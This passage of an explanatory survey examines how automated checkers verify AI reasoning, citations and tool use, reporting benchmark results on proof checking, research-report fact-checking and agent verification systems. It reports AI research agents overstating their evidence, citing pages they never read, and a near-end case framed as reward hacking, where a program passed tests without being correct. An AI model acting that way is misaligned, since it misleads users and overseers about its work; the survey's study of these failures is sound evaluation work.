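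Scores also depended on how the researchers asked for the first error. When they took it from a full list of step verdicts instead of asking for its position, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, but several weaker models got worse. Longer reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's score on the all-steps task from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 quick checks by the smaller gpt-oss-20b barely changed its score. Pandit and colleagues suggest that repeated quick checks can't replace a longer one because a checker has to work through a proof in order.

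Newer models have not raised the top score. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, August 2026) reported 83.9 for GPT-5.4 and 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the all-steps task, with a different prompt. No scores have been found for models released in the second half of 2026, so the performance of the strongest current models on this test is unknown.

### Undergraduate problems and longer traces

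OPV-Bench, which Wu and colleagues built alongside their checker, has 2,202 solutions to problems from school to undergraduate level. Three experts read each solution, ignoring any flaw that two or three sentences would repair. A solution counts as flawed if at least two of them mark errors within two steps of each other. This standard is more forgiving than Hard2Verify's, but scores are still well below those on ProcessBench. For gpt-oss-120b, the score for detecting an error drops from 94.2 on ProcessBench to 75.4 on OPV-Bench, and the score for identifying the step drops from 80.3 to 64.1.

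*Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests checkers on the long traces that reasoning models produce before they answer. Its benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces averaging about 4,400 tokens, from mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. A model groups the steps of each trace into sections, 16 on average, and annotators with a master's degree or doctorate mark the sections that contain errors. The checker has to find all the marked sections and is scored by F1, computed for each trace and then averaged.

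The best checker at release, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8. Reasoning models had no advantage, and o1-preview did worse than the small GPT-4o mini. Wang and colleagues later measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 43.4 under the same scoring rule, a small gain for a much newer model. Either these errors are very hard to find, or checkers and annotators disagree about what counts as an error.

### Which errors get through

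Pandit and colleagues read the verdicts of a fairly strong open checker, Seed-OSS-36B, on olympiad problems and found that it repeatedly accepted claims with too little support. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input. The annotators objected that two polynomials that are equal at one point need not be identical. The checker passed the step without mentioning the generalisation.

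A claim like this is difficult to catch because it may be true. If it is, a checker that recalls the result or tries a few numbers will find nothing wrong. The checker has to examine the argument to find the gap. Some of these misses also come from the instructions. The annotators had to reject unfounded leaps, but the prompt for the all-steps task defined a correct step as one whose content is correct and consistent with what came before. A checker could follow that prompt and still pass a true claim that has no proof.

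An omitted case leaves even less in the text for a checker to find. Claude Sonnet 4 split another problem into cases but omitted the one in which a certain whole number was even and the remainder small. Every sentence it wrote could be correct, so to notice the omission, the checker has to list the possible cases itself and compare them with the proof. Seed-OSS-36B approved this step as well. According to the annotation guidelines, if a proof omits a case at the top level, there is no particular step to mark as wrong.

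Errors late in a long trace may be harder to catch, but the evidence is limited. Most first errors in ProcessBench and OPV-Bench come early, so neither benchmark tests late errors much. Errors in Hard2Verify tend to begin after a few steps, but Pandit and colleagues counted only where they occur, not how often checkers miss them at each position. The low scores on DeltaBench are consistent with longer traces being harder to check, though its traces also differ from those in the other benchmarks in subject and labelling.

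The flawed solutions in Hard2Verify have about five wrong steps each, many of them wrong only because they build on an earlier one. A checker that overlooks the original mistake will probably pass the steps that depend on it too, so one missed error can count several times. GPT-5 often detected that a solution was flawed without locating the first mistake. It found fault with 94% of the flawed solutions when it judged every step, but named the first wrong step in only 63% when asked for it directly.

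### Missed errors and false alarms

Weak checkers on Hard2Verify fail mainly by approving wrong steps. From the strongest general model to the weakest, the share of correct steps approved stays high, but the share of wrong steps caught falls from 79% to about 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 has a milder form of this fault. About 82% of the steps it flagged were wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps. On the school-competition part of OPV-Bench, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 accepted 97.5% of the sound solutions, and its published precision implies that it also accepted about half of the flawed ones.

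The same checker can look too lenient when users read its verdicts by step and too strict when they read them by solution. If one flagged step is enough to reject a proof, even a low false-alarm rate per step can lead to the rejection of many correct proofs. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B passed 89.5% of the correct steps in Hard2Verify but only 55.6% of the correct solutions. A smaller checker, Skywork-PRM-7B, caught 96% of the flawed solutions but passed only 18% of the correct ones.

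False alarms also matter more where errors are rare. In Hard2Verify, 42% of the steps are wrong, and about 91% of GPT-5's flags are right. Suppose GPT-5 caught errors and wrongly flagged sound steps at the same rates on easier work, where only 5% of steps were wrong. In 1,000 steps, it would catch 39 of the 50 errors and wrongly flag about 54 sound steps, so more than half of its flags would be false. Balanced F1 would be the same in both settings.

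### Beyond mathematics

These results may not carry over to other tasks, and programming is the clearest example. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected CodeRQ-Bench, a set of 732 reasoning traces for writing code, summarising it and finding bugs. Three experts labelled the reasoning in each newly collected trace as correct or incorrect as a whole. The researchers then ran three existing evaluators of reasoning, ReCEval, SocREval and CaSE, and found 1,069 cases where the score contradicted the label. Of these, 709 were missed errors and 360 were false alarms. If each evaluator scored every trace, together they flagged about 37% of the flawed traces and 34% of the sound ones, which is close to guessing.

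Li and colleagues attributed the mismatches to five weaknesses, which can overlap. Evaluators accepted plausible claims without checking the repository or documentation, and 85% of the resulting mismatches were missed errors. They also failed to recognise ambiguous tasks, so they approved reasoning that presented one interpretation too confidently. SocREval compared the trace with an answer it had generated, so a mistake common to both looked like agreement. Almost all the resulting mismatches were missed errors.

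The other two weaknesses mostly caused false alarms. ReCEval scored each trace by its lowest step score, so one misjudged step could make a good trace fail. CaSE averaged its step scores, which could reduce the effect of a fatal error. ReCEval also relied on a language-inference model trained on ordinary prose, which misread statements about code. GPT-5.2 made these diagnoses, and a manual review of 65 of them found 61 valid.

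SocREval and CaSE ran on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so newer models might do better. But even a stronger model cannot determine from the trace alone how an unfamiliar library behaves. Li and colleagues built an evaluator with web search and measured how often it scored a correct trace above an incorrect one (chance is 50%). On traces about real software repairs, it did so 64% of the time with search and 48% without. That set has only 111 traces, but search also helped on the other three sets.

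The mix of errors also changes with the field. In DeltaBench, calculation errors make up 15% of the errors in mathematics, while in physics, chemistry and biology, knowledge errors make up 17% and misunderstandings 20%. A program can redo a calculation, but a false statement about a chemical reaction may be consistent with everything else in the trace. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 in Balanced F1 on DeltaBench, about 15 points below its score on Hard2Verify. The difference in subject can't be separated from other causes of this gap, because nearly half of DeltaBench is mathematics and its traces are of a different kind. But the gap does mean that a catch rate measured on olympiad proofs is a poor estimate for traces about code or chemistry, where the checker may need a source as well as the reasoning.

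## How does a checker test whether the evidence supports the conclusion?

Suppose a hospital asks a research agent which of two blood-pressure drugs works better. The agent answers that drug A is more effective because it lowered pressure by 12 points in one trial, while drug B lowered it by 8 in another. It cites a paper for each figure, and the figures match those in the papers. But the second trial's researchers later corrected the 8 to 11. The trials also enrolled different patients. Those taking A had severe hypertension and those taking B had a mild form, and pressure has further to fall when it starts high. The agent also found a third paper that compared the drugs directly and showed no difference between them, but did not mention it.

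A checker could ask whether each claim in this hypothetical answer is true, whether it appears in the cited source, whether the sources together imply the conclusion, and whether the solver left out contrary evidence. The answer passes only the second check, because its claims do appear in the cited sources.

A true claim can also have a worthless citation. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial research agents, includes a report that correctly put Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. Another report said that the British competition regulator closed an investigation of Amazon in February 2024, but it linked to the regulator's real page on the case, which gave the date as 3 November.

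*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) objects that many evaluations treat a claim as true if a source supports it, even though the source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. The checker in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, therefore gives separate verdicts on whether the cited sources support a claim and whether the claim is true. It may use only the sources the report cited for that claim to reach the first verdict, but all the evidence it has to reach the second. It must not treat a page that fails to load as contradicting the claim.

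### Splitting an answer into claims

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) describes the standard method for checking a long answer and cites *FActScore* (Min and colleagues, 2023) as an early example. A checker splits the answer into *atomic claims*, which each make one assertion. For each claim, it opens the cited page or searches for a relevant passage, then judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. It then combines the verdicts, often into the share of claims that are supported.

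Later researchers varied this method. *FacTool* (Chern and colleagues, 2023) added tools, such as a search engine for checking facts and a code interpreter for checking programs. In *Chain-of-Verification* (2023), Dhuliawala and colleagues had a model write questions about its own draft, answer them separately and revise the draft. The REVEAL benchmark (Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) labels whether each step of a reasoning chain is supported by the evidence and whether it is logically correct.

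One share cannot describe both wrong citations and missing ones. *DeepTRACE* (2025) uses two measures. Let C be 1 when a statement cites a source and 0 otherwise, and let F be 1 when that source does support the statement. Summing over all pairs of statements and sources,

citation accuracy = Σ C·F / Σ C

citation thoroughness = Σ C·F / Σ F

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, and four are accurate. There are ten pairs in which a source supports a statement. Accuracy is therefore 4/7, and thoroughness is 4/10. An answer with a single correct citation would have perfect accuracy but very low thoroughness.

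Claims that rest on several sources need a different check from claims that rest on one. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores a claim against each cited source, giving 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. If one paper gives a figure for 2024 and another gives the figure for 2025, neither fully supports a claim about the change, although together they may prove it. *CompareDR* lets its checker combine sources but not fill in a missing premise.

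Splitting can also lose a qualifier. Suppose the report says that drug A lowered pressure by 12 points in patients over 80, but the trial admitted nobody over 75. If the atomic claim is "drug A lowered pressure by 12 points", the paper supports it and the checker misses the error. Losing a qualifier can also cause a false alarm. If a report correctly says that A caused few side effects over eight weeks, a checker may reject the shortened claim "A causes few side effects" because it is broader than the trial's result. Huang and colleagues instead check whole sentences, with the full report as context, and fail a sentence if any part of it lacks support. This keeps the qualifiers, though the label alone does not show which part failed.

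A conclusion can be unsupported even when every atomic claim behind it passes. Singha Roy and colleagues found a report claiming that three techniques, used together, would let very large models run without a sharp rise in response time. The evidence showed that each technique can reduce costs in particular settings, but no source had tested the combination, and each technique adds some overhead of its own. A checker that examines only the three separate claims would approve all of them. To catch the error, a checker has to treat the conclusion as another claim and compare it with the combined evidence.

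### SAFE and questions that need several facts

Kwon and colleagues built SAFE, published in April 2026, for *multi-hop questions*, which require a chain of facts from different passages. Two unrelated methods have the same name. Wei and colleagues' SAFE (2024) fact-checks an answer by splitting it into atomic facts and judging them from Google search results. *Safe* (2025) translates steps of mathematical reasoning into the formal language Lean.

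One of the questions in Kwon and colleagues' training data asks whether the directors of *The Raft of the Dead* and *The World Gone Mad* came from the same country. The solver has to find each director, find each director's country and compare the two. SAFE requires each step to correspond to a single *triple*, two entities and the relation between them, such as (*The Raft of the Dead*, director, Carl Boese). The passages must support both the entities and the relation. The checker assigns an invalid step to one of ten error types in four categories:

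| Category | Error types |
|---|---|
| Procedural | Repeats an earlier step; goes off topic; continues after reaching the answer; finds or infers nothing |
| Attribution | Uses something absent from the passages; contradicts them; skips a link in the chain; overlooks a fact that is there |
| Logical | Draws an inference that the established facts do not prove |
| Final answer | Gives an answer that does not complete the chain |

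In one test question, the solver had to say whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. It placed Lake Eden in New York, citing a passage about a town there called Eden. SAFE's checker labelled the step "contradictory" because another passage places Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada, and its guidance was to correct the location from that passage. When the solver checked its own step, it approved the mistake.

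The checker is an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 11,500 steps, many with errors that a larger model had inserted. Kwon and colleagues tested it on 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, with ten passages per question. Across five solvers, average accuracy rose from 76.7% without a checker to 85.6% with SAFE. The gain was largest on MuSiQue, the hardest dataset, where the average rose from 63.9% to 75.6%. SAFE also beat the better of no checker and a self-check by 4.9 to 11.1 points, depending on the solver. Two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, gained about 3 points each in a test of only 300 questions.

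The choice of questions favoured SAFE. Before sampling them, the researchers removed any for which their own pipeline could not find a chain of triples leading to the answer. This excluded between 3% and 14% of each validation set. Some of the removed questions were faulty, such as one whose answer key gave Lebanon as the nationality of a director whom the passage called Palestinian. But the pipeline also removed some sound questions, and the questions that remained suited a checker trained on triples. The same model, gpt-oss-120b, filtered the questions, helped create the training data and graded the answers, although SAFE kept its lead when a different model graded them.

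Better answers don't show how many bad steps the checker caught, because its guidance also helps the solver find the answer. A Llama solver with 8 billion parameters averaged 77.9% with diagnosis alone and 85.4% with guidance alone, the same as with both. All five solvers ended up between 84% and 86%. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works for any solver, but it could also mean that the checker did a good part of the solving. Of the errors it flagged, 64% were procedural, such as repetition, so most of its interventions did not concern a conflict with the evidence.

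### Checking statutes and procedure

A legal conclusion also needs the right legal basis, a requirement that a triple cannot capture. *LawThinker* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a man who learns that he is not a child's father and asks whether he can reclaim the support he paid. A model answered yes and cited Article 985 of China's Civil Code, which matched the words "unjust enrichment". The answer was right, but the correct basis was Article 122.

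LawThinker is a legal agent that must run a check every time it retrieves something. To check accuracy, the checker looks up the official text of the cited article in a database of statutes. To check relevance, it judges whether the article applies to the facts and, in criminal cases, whether the charge matches the law. To check procedure, it examines whether the agent has followed the required stages of a trial or included the required parts of a document.

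These checks differ in how far they rely on a model's judgement. A database lookup can expose an invented article or a misquotation, but Article 985 would pass because it exists. Only the relevance check could catch the mistake of citing it, and that check depends on a model's judgement. LawThinker's checker uses the same underlying model as the agent, with a separate prompt meant to keep it from adopting the agent's assumptions.

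The gains are largest where the rules are explicit. On J1-EVAL, a set of 508 simulated legal situations, Yang and colleagues compared LawThinker with Search-o1, which had the same retrieval tools but no separate checker. LawThinker raised the score for following the required format from 53.3 to 87.7 in complaints and from 42.7 to 81.4 in defence documents. The score for following civil trial procedure rose from 40.6 to 50.3. But the score for citing the right law rose only from 21.2 to 23.2 in civil cases and from 39.5 to 40.4 in criminal ones. LawThinker also has a memory and tools for drafting documents, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the checker, though removing the checker lowered performance in all six types of situation.

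### How often citations fail

Research agents now mostly cite pages that exist and are on topic, but those pages often don't support the claims. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports, fetched every page the reports cited and used a model to compare the pages with the claims. For 12 of the models, more than 94% of links worked. The share of claims that passed the fact check ranged from 24% for an open model to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its cited pages were relevant, but only 48% of its claims passed.

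When the researchers let the models search more, raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they combine too many passages.

The failure rates they report are probably too high. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, their program also applies it to every earlier sentence in the passage that has no citation of its own. A sentence of commentary can therefore count as a failed citation. The judge also fails any claim it is uncertain about, so a claim the source doesn't address gets the same score as one the source contradicts.

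Human reviewers found fewer problems in *DealsFlow* (2026), a system that screens companies for venture capital investors. Two reviewers rated 240 cited claims in 20 reports and found full support for 84.2% and at least partial support for 93.3%, but 14 of the reports needed a correction, most often because a claim overstated its source. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) used two models to judge citations in answers to biomedical questions. One classified 15.9% of the cited papers as not supporting the claim, and the other 10.6%. The models had only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support in the body of a paper.

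The choice of checker can change the result more than the choice of system. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) applied two checkers to the same 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, a service that answers questions from Reddit comments. MiniCheck, a specialised fact-checking model, found no support for 28.8% of the claims, while a general model acting as judge found none for 11.0%. Only 8.7% of the claims failed both checks. A single published error rate is therefore hard to interpret without some measure of the checker's accuracy.

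A checker that finds a claim's number in the evidence can still be wrong to approve the claim. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced figures in papers written by AI research agents back to the agents' own files. Of 211 results they labelled by hand, 53 lacked support. In 47 of those cases, the number was in the files but described something else. One paper gave 1.57 as a multiplier for the resources a quantum computation needs, while in the files 1.57 was a running time in seconds. A checker that searched only for the value would accept those 47 results, about nine in ten of the unsupported ones.

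Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared two better checks. A language model that saw the claim and the three closest entries in the files accepted about 95% of the supported claims and 36% of the unsupported ones. A program that also compared the words around each number accepted 49% of the supported claims and 13% of the unsupported ones. Precision was similar (89% for the model and 92% for the program), but the program left far more claims unresolved. Most of the claims it did not confirm were supported, so treating them as false would have done more harm than good.

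A source can also be on the right subject without fully supporting the solver's claim. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems received a set of papers and judged how closely each matched a research question. Independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims of a near match. The systems' own checks caught 21 of those 26 and kept 9 of the 12 correct claims. Keeping only the claims that passed the systems' own checks would have raised the share of correct claims from 32% to 64%.

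### How accurate are checkers that search for themselves?

A checker that tests whether a claim is true has to look beyond the cited page, and so do the people who label its test set. Huang and colleagues asked specialists with doctoral-level training to judge claims from research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among them, including 120 with a planted error. The specialists judged 60.8% of these 143 claims correctly, so they missed at least a quarter of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after three rounds of reviewing the verdicts and evidence of increasingly capable AI checkers. The researchers used the revised labels as their benchmark. Excluding the planted errors, 27% of the claims in its test set lacked support, but this rate may not be typical because the researchers deliberately sampled important and risky claims.

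Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents and summarises them. It then asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries may have left out, and searches again if the evidence is insufficient. Its results can be compared with two older approaches in terms of acceptance rates. The rates for unsupported claims are estimates from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

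| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Search-based SAFE (2024), with GPT-4.1 | 41% | about 20% |
| GPT-Researcher, with GPT-4.1 | 99% | about 78% |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-4.1 | 88% | about 24% |
| DeepFact-Eval, with GPT-5 | 92% | about 20% |

SAFE, a search-based checker, reads only short extracts from search results. Huang and colleagues found that checkers of this kind often reject a claim when the search fails to return the right passage. GPT-Researcher, a research agent that they adapted for checking, tends to accept a document on the same topic as support. DeepFact-Eval largely avoids both faults but still accepts about one unsupported claim in five. The comparison may also overstate its accuracy, because two of the three checkers used to help revise the labels were versions of DeepFact-Eval.

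This check is expensive. DeepFact-Eval cost an estimated $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1, and a report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 but lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 76.3%.

### Omitted evidence and unreliable sources

A checker that sees only the passages cited for a claim cannot detect evidence that the solver left out. Singha Roy and colleagues designed SmoothScore to find some of these omissions. For each conclusion in a report, one agent searches all the documents the report cites for support, while another looks for limits, exceptions and contrary results. A model then groups the evidence by topic and scores the conclusion from 1 to 5, where 3 or more means the conclusion materially overstates the evidence.

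All seven systems tested did this often. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions written by GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 3 or more, compared with 45% to 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85% to 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The scores are partly subjective. Two human annotators gave the same score to only 58% of a sample of 73 conclusions, and one of them agreed with just 62% of the model's scores of 3 or more. The rates may therefore be too high, but the gap between the best and worst systems is probably too large to be caused by the scoring.

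One cause of overstated conclusions is that agents cite pages they haven't read. Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on search extracts. Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match the strength of their claims to the evidence. The share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Either change alone had a much smaller effect.

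SmoothScore still searches only the documents that the report cites. In the drug example, it could detect that the two trials enrolled different patients, but it would miss the direct comparison. A checker with access to the full trace could find that comparison among the documents the agent retrieved but did not cite. If the agent had never retrieved it, the checker would need to run its own search, and a search that finds no contrary evidence doesn't prove that none exists. Human reviewers have the same difficulty, though those in *DealsFlow* found nine important issues that the 20 reports did not mention.

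Checkers can notice missing supporting evidence more easily than missing counterevidence. Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage from each question and trained SAFE's checker to recognise the gap and write a search query. Retrieving passages with those queries raised average accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8%. The gap was noticeable because the chain did not reach an answer without the passage. When a solver omits a contrary study, the chain can still look complete.

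Checking against sources also assumes that the sources are right. Singha Roy and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues (2026) in which a single misleading document was enough to produce false conclusions in a finished report. SAFE's checker cannot detect such errors because it accepts the passages it receives as true. Consulting more sources helps only if they are independent, since ten pages that copied the same wrong figure provide no more evidence than one. In the drug example, the second paper still gives 8, and a checker will find the error only if it looks for the correction.

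## How does a checker establish that tools were used correctly?

A customer writes to a shop that the lamp in her last order arrived broken, and an agent has to refund the lamp and email her. This invented task can fail at six points. At each one, a program can settle part of the question and the rest takes judgement:

| Failure | In the refund task | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
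|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent refunds the whole order | Whether the tool exists and the agent may use it | Whether it suits the request |
| Wrong arguments | It enters an earlier order | Whether the order exists and is hers | Whether it is the order she meant |
| Failed execution | The payment service times out | Error codes, missing fields | Whether an empty result is a failure |
| Misread result | The tool returns "pending review" and the agent reports a refund | Whether copied values match | Whether a paraphrase is fair |
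| Call that never happened | The agent claims to have sent an email but never called the email tool | Whether the log contains the call | Whether a vague sentence claims a call |
| Task left undone | Every call succeeds, but the bank later rejects the payment | Whether the final state meets a stated condition | What counts as done |

A program can test arguments against a *schema*, a machine-readable description of a tool's parameters, their types and their permitted values. It can check the log to see whether a call took place. The log is good evidence only if the software around the model writes it, because an agent that could edit the log could also invent a call. A program can also detect altered results by using a *digest*, a short fingerprint computed from a piece of data. If a claim refers to a tool result by its digest, the program can recompute the digest from the log and see whether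 the two match.

Language models can help write these checks. *AutoPyVerifier* has a model draft small Python functions, then searches for a compact set of them that best predicts whether an output meets its target. In tests that included function calling, the final set scored up to 55 F1 points higher than the first drafts.

### A checker with four criteria

*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* describes a system called HEART. One part of HEART plans the tool calls, another fills in the arguments, and a model wrapped around each tool carries out the call. A checker then judges the result on four criteria: task completion, argument consistency, execution validity and constraint satisfaction. If any criterion is not met, the planner receives a diagnosis and makes a new plan.

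A program can check most of execution validity, which concerns runtime errors and the format of the result. For argument consistency, a program can compare the arguments with the schema, but comparing them with the user's intent requires interpreting their meaning. HEART uses a language model to judge all four criteria.

According to its instructions, the checker receives the result, the planned step and the tool's schema, but not the user's original request. If the planner had picked the wrong order in the refund task, the arguments would still match the plan, and the call could pass. The checker also judges one planned step at a time, so if the plan left out the email, it would have no email step to check.

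On ToolBench, a large test built from real web services, HEART passed 75.1% of tasks with the checker and 47.6% without it. The pass rate was also 47.6% when the developers kept the checker but switched off re-planning, so the gain comes from judging and retrying together, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. The pass rate rose to 51.4% with one round of re-planning, 65.9% with two and 75.1% with three, then levelled off. These figures don't measure how often the checker's verdicts were right.

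### Evidence from the record and from the world

Sun and colleagues call the logged tool calls and their results *record evidence*. They use *world evidence* for the state the agent left behind, such as files, database entries or settings. In the refund task, a log entry with the response "accepted" is record evidence, and an entry in the shop's database that marks the lamp as refunded is world evidence.

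The current state of the world, such as the contents of a database, is better evidence than the log of whether a task is done, because an action can succeed when it runs and be undone later. But it is often useless for checking whether the agent followed procedure. If a shop requires a manager's approval before a refund, the database may look the same whether or not the agent asked for approval, and only the log will show whether it did.

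Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, developed a checker that relies on the record. It reads a run and scores it without any special training. An ordinary model judge picks a single score, so many runs end up level. This method instead uses the probability that the model gives to every possible score:

expected score = Σ s · P(s)

Suppose the model gives a run a 10% chance of deserving a 6, a 60% chance of a 7 and a 30% chance of an 8. An ordinary judge would return 7, but the expected score is 7.2. If another run also got a 7 from the judge but had an expected score of 6.8, the method would rank it lower. Kwok and colleagues refine the scores further by repeating the evaluation and by splitting it into separate criteria.

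Ranking five runs takes about five comparisons of a few seconds each. Kwok and colleagues reported 86.5% on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of complex tasks that agents carry out by typing commands in a terminal. But if the agent never displayed a fault in the delivered files, a score based on the record cannot reflect it.

### How Agent-as-a-Verifier reaches a verdict

Sun and colleagues' system, Agent-as-a-Verifier, inspects the delivered result and divides the work among six model roles. A fixed program coordinates the roles and computes every verdict, so a model cannot pass a run just by labeling it as passed.

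The first role turns the run into a *claim graph*, in which each claim points to the claims it relies on. A program generates one claim for every logged tool call and links it to the call with a digest. The model adds the solver's assertions and a final claim about the delivered result. It does this before any check runs, so check results cannot influence which claims the system examines.

A second role lists the requirements that each claim must meet. For the final claim, it has access only to the task and information from before the run. In the refund task, it might require that the database shows a refund for the lamp, that no other item has been refunded, and that the customer has an email about the refund. Each requirement is either mandatory or advisory and specifies the minimum kind of evidence needed to judge it. If a requirement needs world evidence, the log can neither satisfy nor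 refute it.

A critic then looks for checks that are too weak or too strict. A database with two refunds for the same lamp would satisfy all three requirements above, so the list needs a fourth. Requiring the word "lamp" in the email would be too strict, because it would fail a correct message that used the product's name. The critic and the role that repairs the list have up to four rounds, and a claim with an unresolved objection stays unverified.

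For each requirement, another model proposes a procedure, such as a database query or a test program. A separate role runs it in a copy of the final environment, and an auditor checks whether the procedure was adequate and ran as described. The auditor can order up to three reruns. Evidence counts as conclusive if the procedure decides the requirement exactly as written. A careful reading of the code, for example, counts as limited evidence and cannot refute anything.

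The program then applies these rules to the final claim:

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Refuted | Conclusive evidence shows that a mandatory requirement fails |
| Verified | Every requirement holds on conclusive evidence, at least some of it from the world |
| Supported | Every requirement holds, with some world evidence, but part of the evidence is limited |
| Partial | No mandatory requirement fails, but a check could not run in the captured environment or an advisory requirement fails |
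| Unverified | Anything else, including a crashed check or success shown by the record alone |

If the refund also had to reach the customer's bank account, the verdict could be at most partial, because a copy of the shop's database does not include the bank's records. Claims about the solver's reasoning do not affect the final verdict, because a solver can reason badly and still deliver what the task asked for.

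These rules are strict, but their inputs come from models. If a model overlooks a requirement or the auditor accepts an inadequate test, the program will compute the wrong verdict without flagging an error.

### Choosing the best of five runs

Sun and colleagues tested run selection on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of 89 tasks. They replayed each run's commands to reconstruct the files it left behind. In 50 tasks all five runs passed the benchmark's own tests, and in three tasks none did, so the choice of run mattered only in the remaining 36. Agent-as-a-Verifier earned credit on 30 of these. Kwok and colleagues' transcript-scoring method, using the same model (gpt-5.6-luna), earned credit on 24.

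The comparison put transcript scoring at a disadvantage. The interface to gpt-5.6-luna does not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers had to replace the expected score, the method's most distinctive feature, with a choice from a 20-point scale. Kwok and colleagues used a different model that does reveal token probabilities, and their published result on the same runs corresponds to about 28 of 36. The lead over that result is about two tasks, although the models differ.

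The scoring rule also favours Agent-as-a-Verifier. A task counts as a success if any run tied for first place passes. If one passing and one failing run tie, the task still counts as a success, although a user choosing between them at random would get the failing run half the time. A checker that gave every run the same grade would score 36 out of 36. Continuous scores seldom tie, so the rule helps transcript scoring much less. The paper does not report the number of ties, and its two descriptions of the tie-breaker differ. In the main text, ties go to the run that violates fewer advisory requirements, while in the appendix they go to the run with the larger share of verified requirements. The real advantage could therefore be smaller than 30 to 24, but the published figures do not show by how much.

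The six misses had three causes. In two tasks, the system verified a failing run by comparing the agent's work with something else the agent had produced. In one of these, a database recovery task, the checks used the agent's own repaired database as the reference. In two other tasks, the system read the instructions too literally and refuted the only passing run. It refuted one of these runs for importing a standard Python module, because the task named only three permitted libraries. In the last two tasks, the decisive checks could not run. One needed an image-segmentation model that the test environment could not support.

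Sun and colleagues repeated some of the faulty checks with another model, gpt-5.6-terra. In one task, the solver had to find the document that ranked fifth in similarity to a query. The original model had accepted the solver's own ranking as proof, and the ranking was wrong. The claims in gpt-5.6-terra's check were limited to what the log and the file contained, so the verdict changed from verified to partial. The new model also reversed a mistaken refutation caused by a version number missing from a corrupted log entry. But it still accepted the circular database check and still rejected the harmless import.

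### Checking while the agent works

The system can also run alongside the agent. The agent submits claims as it goes, and the checker returns a counterexample when it refutes one. In two of the three tests, an agent that tried to stop without a verified result had to continue, up to three times. The same model served as agent and checker, but the checker could run its own tests. Sun and colleagues compared the agent with and without this help:

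| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved alone | Solved with checker | Solved only with checker | Solved only alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (public problems) | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym (subset) | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

FrontierMath contains advanced mathematics problems. In CyberGym, the agent has to craft an input that crashes a vulnerable program but not its repaired version.

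On one FrontierMath problem, the agent's first answer differed from the correct one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The checker refuted the answer by analysis, and the agent corrected it. Without the checker, the agent submitted the same wrong value as its final answer.

Each agent attempted each task only once, so luck could explain part of the gain. If the checker made no difference, the tasks that only one version solved should split like coin tosses. Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 6 about 5% of the time, 11 to 3 about 6%, and 3 to 0 about 25%. No single benchmark is convincing, but the combined split of 30 to 9 is much less likely to arise by chance.

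It is less clear whether checking itself produced the gain, because the system took about ten times as long and the researchers did not give the unassisted agent the same amount of computing for further attempts. CyberGym is the fairest comparison in this respect because both versions had a two-hour limit per task. The gain there was eight tasks out of 50.

### Was the rejected program reward hacking?

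Sun and colleagues also present a case in which the checker refuted a program that had passed the benchmark's tests. They call the case *reward hacking*, which usually means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task.

The task was to find the largest eigenvalue of a small matrix, and its eigenvector, faster than a reference program. An eigenvector v of a matrix A satisfies Av = λv, where λ is its eigenvalue. For a 2×2 matrix with top row (a, b), the solver used the formula v = (b, λ − a), which is correct in exact arithmetic whenever b is not zero. But computers keep only about 16 significant digits, so if a is very large, λ can round to exactly a, which makes the second entry of v 0.

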